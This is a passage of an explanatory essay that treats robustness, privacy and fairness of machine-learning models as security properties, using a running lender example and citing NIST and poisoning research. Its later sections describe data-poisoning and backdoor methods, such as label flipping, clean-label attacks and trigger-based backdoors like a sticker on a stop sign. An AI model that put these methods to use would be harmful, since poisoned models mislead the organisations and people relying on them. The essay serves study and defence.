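# Trustworthiness as a security property of machine learning: robustness, privacy and fairness together

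## Why the trustworthiness of a model is a question of security

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Organisations now use models in health care, in hiring and in deciding who gets a loan. Engineers and regulators call a model trustworthy when it answers correctly, keeps the records in its training data private, treats groups of people alike, and has other properties that vary from list to list. A developer can check each of these properties on ordinary data before release. Security researchers also require the properties to hold while someone is trying to break them. Trustworthiness in this sense is the degree to which a system keeps a stated set of properties, including when it is under attack.

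An attacker can corrupt a spam filter just by sending email, without breaking into any system. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a firm that stops receiving a supplier's promotional emails because they are going to the spam folder. A competitor of the supplier has flooded the firm with junk mail containing the supplier's name, and the filter, which learns from the mail it receives, has come to associate that name with spam. Nelson and colleagues had described attacks of this kind as early as 2008.

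The competitor attacked through the training data, the labelled examples from which a model learns its behaviour. Few organisations have the resources to collect all of these under controlled conditions. The rest download examples from the internet or take labels from outside vendors, and anyone who can modify those sources can poison the data by altering it or adding to it so that the trained model serves the attacker. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its predictions fit the examples. A developer short of computing power may start from a model that somebody else has trained and adjust it on a smaller dataset, or may hand the whole job to a paid service. Either choice gives another party a chance to tamper with the model. A dishonest service can return a model with a hidden behaviour, though Cinà and colleagues point out that it must keep the model's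 accuracy high, because the customer will test the model before using it.

Training produces a model, in effect a large file of parameters, which an attacker may copy or tamper with. Once the owner deploys it, the model answers queries, for example by classifying an email. At this stage an attacker may need no more access than an ordinary user has. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. A printed sticker, for example, can make a classifier misread a stop sign. In another kind of attack, the attacker sends many inputs and studies the answers to work out what the training data contained.

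### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. No filter, for example, can withstand someone who can rewrite its code. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and any claim of protection applies only to the attacker it describes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a scheme for writing such statements in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. It also matters whether an attacker who can add training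 examples can choose their labels. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, a "black-box" attacker knows almost nothing, and "gray-box" covers the range between. Few real attackers know everything, but researchers assume they do because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker does not depend on keeping its design secret.

Keeping the model secret also protects it less than one might hope. Cinà and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues on attackers who cannot see their target. Such an attacker gathers data similar to the victim's, trains a substitute model on it, designs poisoned data against the substitute and uses the same poisoned data on the real target. The competitor in the spam story needed even less, only the ability to send mail and a reasonable guess that names affect the filter's decisions.

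The scheme's goals follow the three that computer security has long used: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owner intends) and availability (legitimate users can use the system when they need it). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) still describes a secure AI system in these terms, as one that maintains all three by preventing unauthorised access and use. The competitor's attack breaches integrity, because the filter gives the competitor's preferred answer for one sender while handling everyone else's mail properly. If the competitor had poisoned the data so heavily that the filter misfiled everything, the firm would have switched it off, and the attack would have breached availability.

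Vassilev and colleagues replace confidentiality with privacy. The change matters because keeping training data confidential does not guarantee the privacy of the people it describes. Cryptographic methods can hide the data from everyone during training, but the finished model's answers may still reveal it to people who never had access to it.

### The average case and the worst case

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the fraction of test examples it gets right. This average predicts future performance only if future inputs resemble the test examples. Suppose the supplier's messages make up one in every thousand emails, and the poisoned filter misfiles all of them and nothing else. Its accuracy is still 99.9 per cent, even though the competitor has got everything it wanted.

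The security question concerns a maximum. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences and risks interact, write the evasion attacker's task in this form. Take an input x whose correct answer is y. Let the attacker add any change δ whose size is at most ε, and let the loss be a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for

max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y),

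where f is the model. A defender who wants security has to keep this maximum low. Keeping the average loss low over changes picked at random is a much easier task, and a much less useful one. If a model fails on one input in a million, chance will bring that input up about once in a million queries, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time. That is why only worst-case performance is a security property. An average describes inputs that nobody has picked in order to cause a failure, and picking inputs in order to cause a failure is what an attacker does.

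NIST's vocabulary follows the same division. Vassilev and colleagues define accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. In the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) separated inherent risk, such as errors and implementation flaws, from adversarial risk, which comes from the deliberate actions of motivated people. The international standard that NIST quotes defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", so a model can meet that standard for years and still fail when someone first attacks it.

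The "worst case" covers only attacks within a stated limit, such as the bound ε above or, for poisoning, a cap on the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Testing alone cannot establish the worst case, since an attack may fail only because the tester missed a better one. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look powerful and then fall quickly to attacks their designers had not foreseen, and they want those who propose a defence to try to break it too. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, but the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs.

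### What the official lists require

In its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, NIST sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and mishaps, and recovers from them
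- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for it
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity and their control over information about themselves
- fair: its makers look for harmful bias and keep it in check

The other six characteristics depend on validity and reliability, because a system that does not do its job cannot earn trust by being open about it. Accountability and transparency affect all the others. NIST adds that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that trustworthiness depends on all of the attributes together.

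To a security engineer, the remark about the weakest characteristic is a warning, because attackers choose where to attack. If a bank has hardened its loan model against altered applications but neglected what the model reveals about past customers, a sensible attacker will target that information instead. Protecting five properties out of six may do little more than shift the attack to the sixth.

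Other official lists overlap with this one. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the European Union's AI Act, decisions should be explainable, fair, robust and accountable as well as accurate. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, like NIST, centres its machine learning principles on secure, robust and resilient operation.

NIST's list may change, because the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is under revision. In July 2025 the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction directly affects the seventh characteristic, fairness, which the existing text explains partly as a concern for "equality and equity". *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, still uses the framework's characteristics and stresses adversarial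 robustness at every stage of a system's life.

Security is one item on NIST's list, but attacks can undermine several of the others. Poisoned data can make a model invalid, and the sticker on the stop sign makes one unsafe. Queries can expose training records. Duddu and colleagues report attacks that force a model to output false explanations, hiding that it discriminates. Accountability fits this pattern less well because it concerns the organisation around a model as much as the model itself, and altering training data does not change who is responsible.

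Robustness, privacy and fairness are the properties for which the joint question is sharpest. For each of them researchers have numerical measures and working defences, and a defence of one can weaken another. Deployed models also need them together: Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, start from the observation that real models face several of these risks at once. Yet researchers have mostly built their tools for one property at a time. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, surveyed eleven software libraries for testing models and found none that covered security, privacy and fairness together. (Their category of security includes the theft of models, which mainly harms the owner and raises rather different questions.)

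### Whether fairness is a security property at all

People can reasonably dispute whether fairness belongs with robustness and privacy as a security property. Robustness presupposes someone who alters inputs or data, and a privacy attack requires someone who wants to learn private information, but a model can discriminate without an attacker. For example, a lender that trains a model on decades of biased decisions will get a biased model. In their definitions, Duddu and colleagues describe an adversary for evasion, poisoning and every privacy risk they cover, but they trace discriminatory behaviour to bias in the training data or the algorithm. NIST likewise holds that each of its three kinds of bias (systemic, statistical and human) can arise without discriminatory intent.

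The way researchers classify attacks supports the objection. Vassilev and colleagues have no category for attackers whose goal is unfairness. Waheed and colleagues list an attack for every risk in their library except discriminatory behaviour. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) places fairness among "other relevant disciplines", outside AI security. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier classifications, codes 2 per cent of its entries on unfair discrimination as intentional and 78 per cent as unintentional. It codes 75 per cent of its entries on attacks on AI systems and their security weaknesses as intentional. These percentages are shares of the risks experts have written down, so they show how experts think of discrimination rather than how often it happens.

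A test of intent that excludes fairness from security would also exclude privacy. In the same database, only 13 per cent of the entries on compromised privacy are intentional and 55 per cent are not, yet confidentiality is still a goal of security. Similarly, spam filters misfile mail every day without an attacker, but integrity is a security property because an attacker can cause the misfiling on purpose. By the same reasoning, fairness should be a security property if an attacker can cause discrimination on purpose.

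Attackers can make a model unfair by poisoning its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) presents a method for designing training examples that make the model treat groups differently, and it works even when the attacker cannot see the target model. Training a model to be fair does not always prevent this. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) studies models that are required to have equal error rates across groups, and shows that an attacker could make them more discriminatory than models trained without that requirement. The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (2025) seriously damages fairness with very little effect on accuracy, so a customer who checks only average accuracy would accept the poisoned model.

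Some researchers now define fairness under attack in the form that cryptographers use. *Fairis* (2026) sets a rule for how much weight each party's contribution gets when several parties train one model together. One of its stated "security properties" is that a more biased contribution must carry less weight, whatever an adversary with realistic computing power does. This limits the attacker's influence but does not guarantee that the final model will be fair. People outside the field also connect fairness with security. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of how people judge automated decisions such as mortgage approvals, participants saw security partly as protection against discrimination that someone causes by manipulating the system.

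This reply answers only part of the objection. Security can preserve the fairness a model already has, but it cannot make an unfair model fair. A lender who perfectly protects a model trained on biased decisions still has a biased model, and NIST names "highly secure but unfair systems" among the outcomes to avoid. Standards of fairness also differ between cultures and applications, as NIST says. A security claim needs a fixed standard, so that people can tell whether an attack has broken it. Fairness therefore becomes a security property only once someone chooses a measure and a threat model. "This model is fair" specifies neither. An attacker could disprove a more specific claim, such as "The gap in approval rates between these two groups stays below five percentage points, whatever an attacker with control of one per cent of the training data does."

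## What robustness, privacy and fairness each require

The definitions in this section share one example. A lender trains a model on 10,000 records of past loans, 500 of them from members of a minority. Each record lists facts about a borrower, such as income, debts and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. The model approves or refuses each new application. It approves 60 per cent of applicants from the majority and 45 per cent of those from the minority, a gap of 15 percentage points.

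### Robustness to altered applications

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the evasion attacker's search for the most damaging change into a requirement on the whole model. Privacy researchers use ε and δ for other quantities, so from here on c stands for the change to an input and r for its largest allowed size. A robust model keeps the following number small:

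average over (x, y) of [ max over c in S of loss(f(x + c), y) ].

The formula measures how bad the model's answer is for each applicant under the allowed change that worsens it most, then averages the results over all applicants. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those no larger than r.

Mądry and colleagues fix S before they choose a defence. If the value of the formula above is almost zero, no change in S fools the model, however the attacker finds it. A middling value gives a much weaker guarantee. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits stayed above 89 per cent accuracy, but their model for small colour photographs reached only 46 per cent. The formula averages over inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who can also choose the input.

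For photographs, S usually contains changes too small for a person to notice. A loan application has no such natural limit. An applicant can overstate an income but cannot easily change a date of birth, and a postcode cannot change by a fraction. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, faced this problem with a standard set of 45,222 census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They let the attacker change six numerical fields, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and held all the categorical fields fixed. One of the six fields is age, and they state that they are not modelling what real people could do.

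A stated r can be larger than the changes an attacker actually tries. In the same study, the simulated attacker used in training had a stated limit of 0.3 but took ten steps of 0.01, so it never got further than 0.1. The final tests used larger steps. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every change in S, guarantees an upper limit on the damage.

### Robustness to altered records

Robustness now usually covers training data too. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, define it as acceptable behaviour when either the inputs or the training data have changed, by accident or by attack. To state a limit on poisoning, one needs a distance between datasets. The simplest is the number of records one would have to replace to turn D into D′, written d(D, D′). If f_D is the model that results from training on D, its decision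 on application x is robust to k poisoned records when

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ k.

A model's decision on x is certifiably robust to poisoning if replacing any k training records with arbitrary ones and retraining the model would not change it. A looser version lets individual decisions change but limits the overall damage. Duddu and colleagues describe certified robustness to poisoning in this looser way, as an upper bound on the model's loss when the training set contains poisoned records.

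The lender can use the first definition without a clean copy of the data. Distance is symmetric, so if the dataset in hand contains at most k poisoned records, the clean dataset lies within k replacements of it. A certificate computed on the dataset in hand therefore also covers the clean one, though it does not show that the decision is right.

A limit stated as a share of the whole dataset can still allow serious damage to a small group. One per cent of the lender's data is 100 records. Replacing 100 records spread across the majority's 9,500 would be barely noticeable, but replacing 100 of the minority's 500 would give an attacker control of a fifth of the training data for that group.

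### Privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, M, which has to include some randomness. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

In other words, the probability that training on D gives a result in O is at most e^ε times the probability that training on D′ does, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 2.72. If a result has a 10 per cent chance without a particular borrower's record, it then has at most a 27 per cent chance with it. The chance with the record is also at least 3.7 per cent, because the formula still holds when D and D′ are exchanged.

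Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the randomness with a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, a second flip decides the answer. A drug user then says "yes" with probability 75 per cent and anyone else with probability 25 per cent. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that a participant uses drugs, but the surveyor can estimate how many people do because they know the rate of random answers.

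*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) defines leakage through a game that helps explain what ε = 1 means for the lender's customers. The lender trains a model either with or without a certain person's record, and an observer studies the model and guesses which. A membership inference attack is this game carried out in practice.

Suppose the observer starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of seeing that model. The ratio is at most e^1, so odds of 1 to 1 become at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73 per cent. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Keller and colleagues, 2021) shows that the maximum probability is 1/(1 + e^−ε) in general. This limit holds even for an observer who knows every other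 record in the data and watches each step of training, so it also holds for any weaker observer.

Whether 73 per cent is acceptable depends on the secret. A starting suspicion of 10 per cent could rise to at most 23 per cent with ε = 1, but it could rise to 94 per cent with ε = 5, which provides almost no privacy.

The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some researchers count datasets as neighbours when one has an extra record, others when one record has been replaced. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so ε = 1 under the first definition guarantees only ε = 2 under the second.

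The choice of δ also matters. An algorithm that picks one of the 10,000 records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the formula under the replacement rule with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, although it is certain to expose somebody. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of records. The common description of δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails is only roughly right. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100,000 keeps the ratio within a factor of e^1.1, except on results whose combined probability is at most about 14 in 100,000. In the paper's simulations with normally distributed noise, the limits on an observer's belief failed far less often than the theory allows.

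Differential privacy protects what is specific to one person. If the model shows that people with high debts rarely repay, anyone can apply that to a neighbour with high debts, whether or not the neighbour's record was in the data. It also doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole. A property inference attack might reveal that 5 per cent of the lender's borrowers belong to the minority, and the formula hardly restricts such an attack because one record moves that share by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Duddu and colleagues note that formal protections against property inference exist for database queries, but adapting them to machine learning is an open problem. Even for individuals, protection based on a correct formula can fail in practice. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) lists common pitfalls for people who buy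 or build such systems.

### Fairness

Let A be the applicant's group, 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and let Y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not. Demographic parity requires that

Pr[f(X) = 1 | A = 0] = Pr[f(X) = 1 | A = 1].

This condition requires the model to approve the same share of each group. The lender's model misses it by 15 percentage points, approving 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other. It also fails the 80 per cent rule, a looser test from US legal practice, under which the lower approval rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher. The lender's lower rate is three-quarters of the higher.

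Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could meet it by choosing carefully among majority applicants and approving minority applicants almost at random. This can happen without any ill will if the model has seen few minority records, as here. The other objection is that when the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity forbids even a perfect model, one that approves exactly those who would repay. They propose equalized odds instead:

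Pr[f(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] = Pr[f(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y], for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Among people who would repay, the model must approve the same share of each group. The same must hold among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for those who would repay.

The approval rates alone do not determine whether the lender's model satisfies equalized odds. Suppose 75 per cent of majority applicants and 50 per cent of minority applicants would repay, and that in both groups the model approves 75 per cent of those who would repay and 15 per cent of those who would not. The approval rates are then 60 and 45 per cent, and equalized odds holds. Now suppose that 75 per cent of both groups would repay, and that the model approves only 55 per cent of the minority applicants who would repay, with its other rates unchanged. The approval rates are again 60 and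 45 per cent, but a minority applicant who would repay is 20 percentage points less likely to get the loan than a majority applicant who would repay.

Rivas and Frank give an identity that separates these cases. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, T for the approval rate among those people and F for the approval rate among the rest. Then

approval gap = p₀(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − p₀)(F₀ − F₁) + (p₀ − p₁)(T₁ − F₁).

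The first two terms measure unequal treatment of people with the same outcome. The third comes from the difference in repayment rates between the groups. In the first version of the example, the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.25 × 0.60, which accounts for the whole 15-point gap. When repayment rates differ, a model can therefore satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if T equals F. Such a model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which makes it useless to the lender, so someone has to choose between the two definitions.

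The choice has practical effects. When Rivas and Frank trained a small neural network to resist evasion, it recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by about 10 points under attack. Adding a limit on the demographic parity gap reversed this, and the network then favoured high-earning women by about 10 points. (These are averages over three runs that varied a good deal.)

Both definitions use only group membership, decisions and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations people would judge differently can produce the same statistics, because the statistics don't reflect how the outcomes came about. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate part of Y. Small groups add statistical uncertainty. An approval rate of 45 per cent measured on 500 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so checking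 a promise to keep the gap below five points would require a larger sample.

### Each property as stability under a change

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for causal methods, offer a way to read all these requirements at once. Each one demands that the model's behaviour stay the same under some change, and the requirements differ in what changes and when. Their "robustness" means steady performance when the surroundings shift, for example when a hospital model moves to another hospital. The reading extends easily to attacks:

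| Requirement | What changes | When | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion robustness | One application, within S | At the time of use | The decision on that application |
| Poisoning robustness | Up to k training records | Before training | Decisions on new applications |
| Differential privacy | One training record | Before training | The probability of every result of training, up to ε and δ |
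| Demographic parity | The group of applicants | At the time of use | The approval rate |
| Equalized odds | The group, among people with the same outcome | At the time of use | The approval rate |

The table shows that privacy and poisoning robustness are closely related. Strobel and Shokri describe both as insensitivity to changes in the training data. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record (and implies weaker limits for several) on everything training produces, including every parameter. Poisoning robustness covers changes to many records but requires only that the predictions stay stable. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) treats fairness and differential privacy as two forms of one principle, each of which can protect a search algorithm from an adversary who adapts to its answers. Fairness in that paper concerns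 which items a search returns, so the result does not transfer to groups of borrowers.

Group fairness fits the reading less well than the others. A natural test is to change one applicant's recorded group and check that the decision stays the same, but a model that doesn't use the group as an input passes automatically. Such a model can still treat the groups differently, because other fields, such as the postcode, reveal the group. Rivas and Frank withheld sex from their models, and the gap between men and women was still nearly 19 points on unaltered data. Demographic parity compares two sets of different people, so it can fail without any change to anyone's record.

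Stability alone is also too easy to achieve. A lender that refuses everybody has a model that no applicant can fool and no poisoner can shift. It reveals nothing about past borrowers and treats all groups alike. Any useful list of requirements therefore includes accuracy, which demands that decisions do change when something relevant changes. Binkyte and colleagues locate the conflicts between the properties here: accuracy rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the outcome, including patterns that the other requirements tell it to ignore. (Their remedy is to work out which patterns reflect real causes.)

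### What "jointly" adds

A lender could train one model that resists evasion, another that is private and a third that is fair, and still have nothing it could safely use. A joint requirement concerns a single model. It states every limit in advance, and all the limits have to hold at once against an attacker who may combine attacks. For the lender it might read:

For every dataset D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ k, the model trained on D′ keeps its average worst-case loss over S below L, and keeps its approval gap below g even when applicants alter their entries within S. The training algorithm is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

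The lender must specify S, k, L, g, ε and δ. Private training is random, so some runs turn out worse than others, and the lender must also state how often a run may exceed the limits on loss and on the gap.

The robustness requirement is written as one statement because an attacker can combine poisoning and evasion. Suppose the lender tests for poisoning by checking decisions on ordinary applications, and for evasion by altering applications to a model trained on clean data. Both tests can miss a backdoor. The attacker plants training records that teach the model to approve any application for exactly 7,777 dollars, then applies for that sum. The first test misses the backdoor because ordinary applications don't trigger it, and the second because a model trained on clean data doesn't have it. The lender will find it only with a test that allows changes to both the training data and the application.

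An attack on one property can also damage another that the attacker does not care about. Rivas and Frank's simulated attacker tried only to cause wrong predictions, but on models with no defence the attack also widened the gap between men and women, by 4.91 points for a simple linear model and 5.58 points for the small neural network. Training against evasion prevented most of this widening but barely changed the gap on unaltered data, which stayed above 18 points. A joint requirement must therefore limit both the size of the gap and how much it changes under attack.

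They then put both demands into one training problem, which is to minimise the loss on attacked examples while limiting the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This requirement covers robustness and fairness together, but it leaves out privacy and poisoning. The limit also applies to predicted probabilities, whereas people are affected by the final yes-or-no decision. Rivas and Frank therefore measured the gap in decisions separately, and they do not claim that their method guarantees a limit on that gap.

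Differential privacy is the part of the lender's statement that copes best with poisoning. Its guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those that already contain an attacker's records, so poisoning cannot void it as long as the lender runs the algorithm correctly. A fairness test on one trained model does not cover all those datasets. A mechanism meant to enforce fairness may even help an attacker. *Fairis* points out that when several parties train a model together, an attacker can exploit a rule that weights their contributions by fairness. Combining separate tools does not by itself produce the joint property either. *GuardFed* (2025) also tested training by several parties, and in most of its tests without an attacker, a hybrid of separate techniques for accuracy and fairness showed the most bias of the methods compared.

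### Language models

A language model produces text, so the fairness definitions carry over best when it acts as a classifier. If the lender asks one to answer "approve" or "refuse" to each application, approval rates and error rates mean what they meant before. However, a dishonest auditor can distort the measurements. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests a setting in which several auditors pool their measurements of a language model's demographic parity gap. Without a defence, a single dishonest auditor could make a nearly fair model appear fair in every run, a moderately unfair one in 40 per cent of runs and a very unfair one in 5 per cent. The paper's defence remained effective when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest.

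The fairness definitions are harder to apply to free text. Binkyte and colleagues suggest changing "he" to "she" in a request for a recommendation letter and requiring the two letters to have equivalent meaning, apart from differences that the task justifies. Someone then has to judge which meanings are equivalent and which differences are justified. Equalized odds has no obvious counterpart here, because a recommendation letter has no correct answer to use as Y.

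For evasion robustness, S, the set of changes an attacker may make, is hard to define for text. One can add a small number to a pixel or an income, but there is no equally natural measure of a small change to a sentence. Inserting "not" adds one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. A limit on the number of edited words is therefore easy to state but often fails to reflect changes in meaning. For poisoning, a limit on the number of poisoned examples suits language models better than a limit on their share of the training set, since one per cent of a training set drawn from much of the web is more text than most attackers could plant.

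The formula for differential privacy applies unchanged to language models, and developers have trained large ones with it. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a record. If the lender's files mention a customer in fifty documents and each document counts as one record, the stated ε limits the effect of one document, and the limit for the customer is much weaker. Repetition also increases the risk of leaks. Duddu and colleagues report that duplicates in the training data make generative models more likely to memorise text and reproduce it word for word. A lender that fine-tunes an existing language model on its own files with differential privacy can offer this guarantee to its own customers, but not to the people whose writing was used to train the original model.

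## How poisoning corrupts a model's predictions

The lender's joint requirement has to hold even when an attacker controls k of the training records. How much damage those records can do depends on how the training process responds to them. A poisoner has to choose the records before the lender trains the model and cannot be sure that the finished model will behave as planned, whereas someone who alters a loan application can see the lender's decision and try again.

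### An attack in two levels

Researchers write the poisoner's task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let D be the clean records and P the poisoned ones. The lender cannot tell them apart, so training looks for the model that fits both:

f_P = the model f with the lowest average loss on D ∪ P.

The attacker chooses P with this step in mind, and looks for

max over all P with at most k records of G(f_P),

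where G is a score for how well the finished model serves the attacker. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey, give the version in which G is the model's loss on a separate set of clean records, so the attacker wants as many errors as possible. Other attacks keep the inner problem and change the score:

| Type of poisoning | What earns a high score G |
|---|---|
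| Indiscriminate | Wrong decisions on ordinary applications |
| Targeted | The attacker's chosen decision on one application, or on a few |
| Backdoor | The chosen decision on every application with the trigger, and normal decisions on the rest |
| Against robustness | Decisions that a small change to the application can overturn |
| Against running cost | Slow answers or high energy use, with normal decisions |

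Attackers can rarely solve this problem exactly. A poisoned record affects G only through training, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model to learn the effect of each adjustment. The attacker can use calculus as a shortcut, but the exact formula requires a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, which is a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations. According to Zhao and colleagues, Muñoz-González and colleagues did this for neural networks in 2017, and in 2020 an attack called MetaPoison worked against Google's commercial training service.

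The formula implies that a defence has to keep the maximum of G low over every possible P. As with evasion, surviving every published attack does not prove that a defence does this.

### Indiscriminate poisoning

An attacker who poisons indiscriminately wants the model to be wrong so often that its owner cannot use it. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a system that generated detection rules for computer worms. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from legitimate messages. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and threw out legitimate mail.

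The simplest method is to flip labels, for example by marking good borrowers as defaulters. The attacker has to flip many labels, because the correct records outweigh a small number of false ones. Suppose 75 of every 100 similar past borrowers repaid, and the model approves people when most borrowers like them repaid. The attacker has to flip 26 of those 75 labels to make defaulters the majority. To do this for every kind of applicant, the attacker would need to flip the labels on about a quarter of the lender's records.

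In 2012 Biggio and colleagues reduced the amount of poisoned data needed by solving the two-level problem for one family of simple models, so that each poisoned record did as much harm as possible. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale well to large neural networks. Feng and colleagues later found a method that needs less computation and gives its poisoned examples believable labels, but they assumed that the attacker controls the entire training set, which Cinà and colleagues consider unrealistic.

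A lender can also detect indiscriminate poisoning by testing the model on fresh, clean records. It will see the accuracy fall and won't deploy the model, although by then it has paid for the training. The danger is greater when a model keeps learning after release, because nobody tests it between the poisoning and the damage. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users taught it to make offensive statements in less than a day. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a longer survey, mentions a Chinese and a Korean chatbot to which the same thing happened.

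### Targeted and backdoor poisoning

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one particular decision, such as approval of a certain application, and needs everything else to look normal. Suppose the lender tests its model on 2,000 held-back applications and gets about 90 per cent of them right. Chance alone moves this result by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. The attacker's application isn't among the 2,000, and even if it were, one wrong decision would move the result by only 0.05 points.

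An attacker who controls the labels can insert a few records that resemble the target and carry the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder case, clean-label poisoning, in which someone honest assigns the labels. Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 on neural networks, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features and then classify the features. They altered training photographs so slightly that people still saw a parrot, for example, while the features almost matched those of a particular photograph of a dog. Training on the altered photographs, honestly labelled "parrot", led the network to classify that dog as a parrot.

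The attack works only when the victim reuses an existing network and retrains just its final classifying step, because retraining the part that computes the features removes the match. Later researchers surrounded the target with several poisoned examples instead of relying on one match. Zhao and colleagues report that one such attack succeeded half the time against networks the attacker could not inspect, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned.

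A backdoor is more useful to the attacker because it works on any input that contains the trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign classifier so that it read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign. They needed to know almost nothing about the model except that it was flexible enough to learn both the ordinary task and the extra rule. Researchers have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. They have also built triggers that people cannot see and that differ from image to image, though these take far more computing to produce.

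Ordinary tests also miss backdoors, such as the earlier example triggered by requests for exactly 7,777 dollars. Suppose one ordinary applicant in 10,000 asks for that sum. A test set of 2,000 applications then has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such request. If it includes one, the model's measured accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points.

A rare trigger also reduces the number of poisoned records the attacker needs. When an attacker flips labels at random, the flipped records have to outnumber the clean ones that contradict them. Hardly any clean record mentions 7,777 dollars, so a handful of poisoned records can determine what the model learns about that sum.

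Some attacks target a subpopulation, such as all applicants from one district, rather than one individual or everybody. The amount of poison grows in proportion to the size of the subpopulation. Vassilev and colleagues report that Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced these attacks, also proved a result on the impossibility of defending against them in general.

### Poisoning that weakens other protections

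A lender may train its model to resist evasion and hold robustness certificates for its decisions. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* that poisoning the training data can shrink those certificates.

The certificates in question come from randomised smoothing. The owner adds random noise to an input many times, lets the model classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the leading answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the decision cannot change for any alteration smaller than

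r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

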